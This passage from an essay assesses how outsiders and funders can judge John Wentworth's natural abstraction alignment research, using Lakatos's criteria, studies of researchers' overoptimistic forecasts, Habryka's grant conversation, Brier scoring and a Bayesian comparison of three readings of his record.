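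When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unknown planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune very close to that position. When Mercury strayed too, they again kept the laws and proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Nobody could tell in advance which proposal would succeed.

For Wentworth, the hard core is the natural abstraction hypothesis and the belief that alignment depends on understanding abstraction. The protective belt contains his mathematical definitions, his choice of goals for an AI and his methods for building tools.

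His changes to the definitions were more than excuses. The maximum-entropy conjecture was a bold claim that could have failed, and by 2023 he thought it had probably done so. Natural latents led to a new theorem about when one mind can translate another's concepts. If theorems counted as predictions, the programme would be progressive, at least up to 2025.

Lakatos also required successful predictions about the world, and Wentworth offers little of this kind. The 2025 Update comes closest with a remark about commutative diagrams, which require two routes through a calculation to give the same answer. When he applied them to neural networks, some of the approximate solutions had sparse activations, meaning only a few units were active at once, but interpretability researchers already knew that sparse patterns were common.

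A fact that was already known can still be evidence for a theory. Einstein's theory of gravity gained a lot of support in 1915 by explaining Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for decades, because he hadn't adjusted the theory to fit it. For sparse activations to count as evidence in the same way, Wentworth would have to publish the derivation and show that it doesn't assume sparsity at any step.

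A well-known weakness of the test is that it has no time limit. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover, so its members can always ask for more time. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that no one can use such a standard to decide when to stop. Unlike most scientists, Wentworth has a time limit, because he needs results before AGI arrives. A programme that became progressive in 2040 might be a major success for the theory of concepts but come too late to help The Plan.

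A fairly small experiment could give the programme its first clear success or failure. Someone could train two image networks separately on the same photographs, divide the pictures into patches, and look for natural latents in each network. Before comparing the two sets of latents, they would publish how closely they expected them to match. The experiment would test whether real networks meet the translation theorem's conditions closely enough for the theorem to matter, not whether the theorem is true.

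## How far an outsider can rely on a researcher's own report

Until someone runs an experiment like that, most of what an outsider knows about natural abstraction research comes from Wentworth. Funders deciding whether to pay for more of it and students deciding whether to join in need to know which parts of his account to believe, and many of them can't check the mathematics.

### How well scientists predict their own results

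Clinical trials are useful for studying this because the people who run them register a finishing date in advance. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of 740 new trials how likely various scientific and operational outcomes were, then compared their forecasts with what happened.

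| Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial finishes on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |
| It recruits enough patients | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| The main result favours the treatment | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The leaders' predictions of their finishing dates scored much worse than that.

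Trial leaders were better at predicting whether the treatment would work than whether the trial would finish on time. If you pick one trial that succeeded and one that failed, about three-quarters of the time the leader of the successful one had given the higher probability of success. The same comparison for finishing on time gives 55%, hardly better than chance. Only one in six of the leaders contacted took part, so these results may not apply to the others.

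AI researchers are also too optimistic about their own papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Respondents could read in the survey that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of submissions, yet the median author gave their own paper a 70% chance of acceptance. The conference accepted about 26%. Forecasts up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that, papers with higher forecasts were no more likely to be accepted.

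Authors judge their own papers better when they compare them with one another. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) used authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML, another large AI conference. Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked first received about 20 citations on average, and those ranked last about 10. The rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did, but 5 of the 22 most-cited papers had at least one author who ranked them last.

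The same authors also had a realistic idea of how reliable their rankings were. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these authors gave, on average, a 37% chance that reviewers would score their lowest-ranked paper at least as high as their highest-ranked one. This happened 42% of the time.

An outsider should trust Wentworth's comparisons of his own projects more than the dates he forecasts. He calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and the image editor a major mistake. Natural latents probably are his best work, but an outsider can't judge from his ranking whether they are good enough.

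Outside experts make mistakes too. Clinical Research News' *Experts Struggle To Predict Trial Outcomes* (2018) reports that experts forecast clinical trials poorly and are usually too pessimistic. People in the planning-fallacy experiments were also too pessimistic when they predicted somebody else's finishing date.

Benjamin and Kimmelman, in *The Research Optimist's Defense*, consider several defences of optimism in researchers, including that it may do some good and that it is hard to interpret because researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities. The first seems plausible for Wentworth, since few people would spend five years on this problem if they expected to fail. But a funder can value that optimism without believing the forecasts it produces.

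### What weakens Wentworth's account

Wentworth wrote nearly all the yearly reports himself, and few of his forecasts have come due. A separate account from Lorell would help more than one might expect, because co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when Rastogi and colleagues asked them to rank their joint papers.

Wentworth also decides what counts as success, and his standard for the image experiments rose between 2022 and 2024. A funder who reads only his verdicts can't tell whether the results or the standard changed.

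Some of John Wentworth's results are unpublished, partly because he fears misuse. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, he says he has to worry that his work is dangerous to share "in exactly the worlds where it's most useful". This is a reasonable worry, but it means outsiders might see very little whether he had found something important or nothing at all. If he has important results that he can't publish, he could show them to a reviewer he and the funder both trust. The Long-Term Future Fund did something similar in 2021, when it asked an outsider, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, to review a grant to an anonymous researcher.

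Independent researchers also need money. Bergal (2023) writes in *April 2023* that the fund received about 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. It raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Nothing suggests that Wentworth distorted his results to get a grant, but anyone in his position had a growing incentive to sound promising.

### Why admissions of failure count for more

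Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher reports good progress in 90% of the years when the work is going well and in 70% of the years when it isn't. A report of good progress then multiplies the odds that the work is going well by only 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3. A report of poor progress multiplies the odds that it is going badly by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, because researchers rarely report poor progress when the work is going well.

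Wentworth has made many admissions of this kind, about the missing algorithms, the image editor and the paradigm that never emerged. He also lowered his estimate of the odds of a good outcome to below 50%.

The lowered odds are the most convincing of his admissions. Admitting that a finished project failed carries fairly little risk, and can even make the next one sound more credible. It is riskier to tell readers that the research you still want them to support is less likely to succeed than you used to think. His admissions also make the rest of his account more believable, though they can't correct mistakes he hasn't noticed.

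Researchers who publish no forecasts never have to make such admissions. MIRI's 2018 announcement and Jenner's agenda gave no dates, so nobody can say how late they were. If funders penalise Wentworth for his missed forecasts but don't penalise others for publishing none, they will teach researchers not to make forecasts. It would be fairer to assume that a researcher who publishes no forecasts is about as overoptimistic as the leaders of those clinical trials. The 2025 Update gives no dates or probabilities for the next steps, so Wentworth may now be harder to check too.

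### What one funder could find out

In 2023 Oliver Habryka was evaluating Wentworth's application to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the two published their conversation about it. Habryka began with a deliberately crude summary, that Wentworth was working on how to identify an AI's concepts "just like everyone else these days". He then asked:

- what it means for a latent variable to mediate between two parts of a system
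- whether the theorem applied to two programs that add numbers in different ways
- how the research would help to stop AI from killing everyone
- why Wentworth wanted to build products instead of writing up his proofs

Habryka understood the central claim well enough to restate it. If two systems both model a gas, and one of them has a variable that explains everything distant patches have in common, then he should be able to work out the temperature from that variable. He also noticed that the claim would not cover a system that has no such variable, such as one that looks up every answer in an enormous table. Wentworth agreed, and said he had separate reasons to think minds would tend to have such variables.

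Habryka's best test was about oak trees. Wentworth had said that the DNA sequence oaks share must be part of any "essence of oak-ness" that explains what oaks have in common. He was then using the weaker form of redundancy, which leaves out only one part at a time.

1. Someone carves Wentworth's social security number into two oak trees.
2. If you ignore any one oak, at least one carved tree is left, so you can still read the number.
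3. The number therefore passes the redundancy test, although it obviously isn't part of what makes something an oak.

An outsider can find a real problem with a definition by thinking of a strange example, such as Habryka's number carved into some oaks. Wentworth called it a great example. He said the test for what belongs to a concept should let you ignore more than one tree, and that a number carved into enough oaks really would become part of the concept. The strict redundancy condition that he and Lorell used in 2025 also excludes Habryka's number, because nobody can read it from an uncarved oak.

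Habryka couldn't check the proofs this way. He said he was confused about how the results could hold approximately, but accepted it for the time being. Later he asked for a rough outline of a proof, then decided to spend the time on broader questions. The mistake that Gillen and Harwood found in 2025 was in a proof about approximation, and finding it took them about 20 hours, which is longer than a funder can spend on every theorem.

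Wentworth said he wanted to build products because the number of people who had usefully built on his technical work was "close to zero". Fewer than half a dozen had found technical problems in it. Habryka thought six people was "kind of decent", and wasn't sure that quantum mechanics had needed more. He also thought that publishing arguments helps researchers to be right, as well as attract followers. The 2025 mistake supports this second view, because outsiders found it by reading a published proof.

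Readers disagreed about how much Wentworth should have to explain. One complained that the work was all about random variables and diagrams, and wanted to see it identify the concepts in a real language model such as GPT-2. Another thought that someone like Wentworth shouldn't have to justify his research at all, because doing so would lead him to look for ideas that are easy to explain instead of ideas that are right. That is a real risk, but without some explanation a funder can't distinguish a brilliant researcher from one who is stuck. Wentworth said the discussion of feedback was about how he and Lorell could stay in touch with reality, not about conditions for funding.

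The Long-Term Future Fund had judged Wentworth quite differently two years earlier. Its *May 2021* (2021) explains a $35,000 grant for the original project, which four of the fund's six managers gave the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the explanation, found the project exciting but would have supported it even if he hadn't, because he thought people who had done good work deserved "a sort of tenure". He added that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski all thought highly of Wentworth's work.

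Judging a researcher by past work avoids relying on their forecasts and suits a small grant, but it becomes a weaker basis for funding as years pass without the promised tools. The three endorsements are also weaker evidence than three independent ones, because Hubinger, Garrabrant and Demski all belonged to the same small research community and might have shared its blind spots. Elsewhere in the document, a manager assessing another independent researcher warned that independent researchers can lose touch with what a field needs, and recommended that they share unfinished work more widely.

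### Scoring a single probability

One forecast to score is Wentworth and Lorell's fear, which they put at more than 80%, that the 2025 mistake was fatal for a large part of their theory. If we take the forecast as exactly 80% and count it as wrong, because Lorell later proved the main conjecture, its Brier score is

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

This is a bad score, but here they were too pessimistic about their own work, so it doesn't fit a simple story of overoptimism.

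A checker could also score the forecast as correct, arguing that part of the theory was lost because Lorell's theorem is still too weak to be useful in the coin example. The score would then be (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Wentworth's 40% forecast that the field would converge on interpretability scored 0.16, so his average over the two is either 0.40 or 0.10, depending on how the checker settles this one ambiguous question. An average of 0.40 is much worse than the 0.25 he would get by always answering 50%, while 0.10 is much better.

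A forecaster can also get a good score just by knowing how often things fail. Rastogi and colleagues point out that if a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, someone who reads none of them and gives each a 25% chance scores 0.1875, where lower is better. Someone who gives every paper 80% scores 0.49.

Calibration is a separate question. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time, and a single result gives very little evidence about that. Wentworth's 40% forecast didn't come true. The chance of that was 60% if he is well calibrated, and 90% if the things he calls 40% likely happen only 10% of the time. The result therefore favours poor calibration by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

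To measure the true rate to within 10 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, a checker needs n forecasts, where

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / n) ≤ 0.1

This gives n ≥ 93, which would take more than 46 years at two such forecasts a year. Wentworth could solve most of this problem by making 20 small forecasts a year, such as whether an experiment will work or whether he will finish a proof by March.

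### Weighing the three readings

Wentworth's record could reflect ordinary research uncertainty, an intractable problem or deconfusion. We can weigh these explanations using Bayes' rule. We give each one a starting probability, multiply it by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

The example below uses two pieces of evidence: there is no working tool after five years, and outsiders have checked and extended the theorems. The starting numbers are illustrative. For simplicity, the calculation treats the readings as alternatives. It also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each reading.

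| | Ordinary uncertainty | Intractable problem | Deconfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of no tool by now | 20% | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of theorems that survive checking | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Product | 0.056 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Result | 22% | 45% | 33% |

The product for an intractable problem is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.114. The three products add up to 0.254, so the probability that the problem is intractable is 0.114 / 0.254, or about 45%. The missing tool is strong evidence against ordinary uncertainty, and the theorems favour deconfusion over intractability.

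The result depends a lot on some of the inputs and very little on others:

| Change | Ordinary uncertainty | Intractable problem | Deconfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 50%, 20% and 30% | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| Start at 20%, 70% and 10% | 10% | 74% | 16% |
| Good theorems are 10% likely if the problem is intractable | 31% | 21% | 47% |
| Good theorems are 60% likely if the problem is intractable | 15% | 62% | 23% |
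| A missing tool is 50% likely under ordinary uncertainty | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| A missing tool is 80% likely if the problem is intractable | 24% | 41% | 36% |

The starting probabilities matter most, and they depend mainly on what the research is compared with. Someone who compares it with failed alignment projects will start with a much higher probability that the problem is intractable than someone who compares it with student theses, so two people could agree about everything Wentworth has done and still disagree about whether to fund him.

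The strength of good theorems as evidence of progress depends partly on how likely they would be if the problem were intractable. They are weak evidence if capable people can usually prove neat theorems about this kind of definition, even when it turns out not to be useful. A funder can ask a mathematician about this without asking them to judge the whole programme.

Wentworth's optimism doesn't help an outsider choose between the three readings if he would sound equally hopeful under all of them. The probability of his sounding hopeful then multiplies every product by the same number, which cancels out when the products are compared.

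### Evidence from other people

A checked proof is the easiest evidence for a non-mathematician to use. Wentworth and Lorell published the full proof of their main theorem in an appendix, so a funder can pay a mathematician to check it without their help. Relying on the computer-checked proof from 2026 takes even less trust. But a correct theorem might still be useless, so a funder needs other evidence to judge whether the theory helps with anything.

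Bounties are a good sign because they give strangers a reason to study the work, as Wentworth and Lorell's did for Gillen and Harwood. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence that a problem is hard, since few people know the subject and $500 is not much for weeks of skilled work. A funder could offer a larger prize for a working tool and have an independent judge decide whether it works.

Replication has barely begun. Wentworth's 2021 mesh experiment would be a good place to start because it mostly uses standard matrix calculations.

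The best evidence that the theory is useful is that other people use it, rather than just mention it. A funder should look for someone who used natural latents to solve a problem they would have had trouble solving otherwise, ideally someone who didn't already believe in The Plan.

Some outside evidence supports the natural abstraction hypothesis without supporting Wentworth's theory of it. He and Lorell cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different neural networks largely develop similar internal representations. That makes shared concepts more plausible, but the finding does not depend on the idea of natural latents.

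A student who knows the relevant mathematics could produce some of this evidence by checking a published proof or trying to find natural latents in a small network. They would learn whether the result is sound and whether they enjoy the work.

### What to ask for in the next plan

The steps in *The Plan − 2023 Version* are only one possible route, so forecasts about the problems Wentworth works on every day would be more useful than a new list of steps. A funder could ask for:

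- **Forecasts that anyone can score.** For example, he could give the probability that by the end of 2027 he will have published a theorem about which systems people can represent as boxes joined by wires. About 20 smaller forecasts for the coming year would show much sooner how well calibrated he is.
- **A ranking of the year's results, from best to worst.** Outside reviewers could score the same results. Su and colleagues' method for conference papers shows how to combine the two. If reviewers score four results 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third is better than the second, the method replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The total is still 22, so the author can change the order but can't raise the overall score. This works only if the author is honest, and just 59% of the ICML authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected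 decisions.
- **A list of unpublished projects.** It should include the second image project, with how long each one took and why it stopped. If the details are dangerous, he could show them to a trusted reviewer instead.
- **A fixed test for tools.** He should describe the system, the task and the passing score before he starts, so that "quite well" means the same thing every year.
- **A separate assessment by Lorell**, written before he reads Wentworth's.
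- **A result that would make him stop.** He could say, for example, that he will give up on natural latents as a basis for tools if two independent teams fail to find useful ones in trained image networks by an agreed date.
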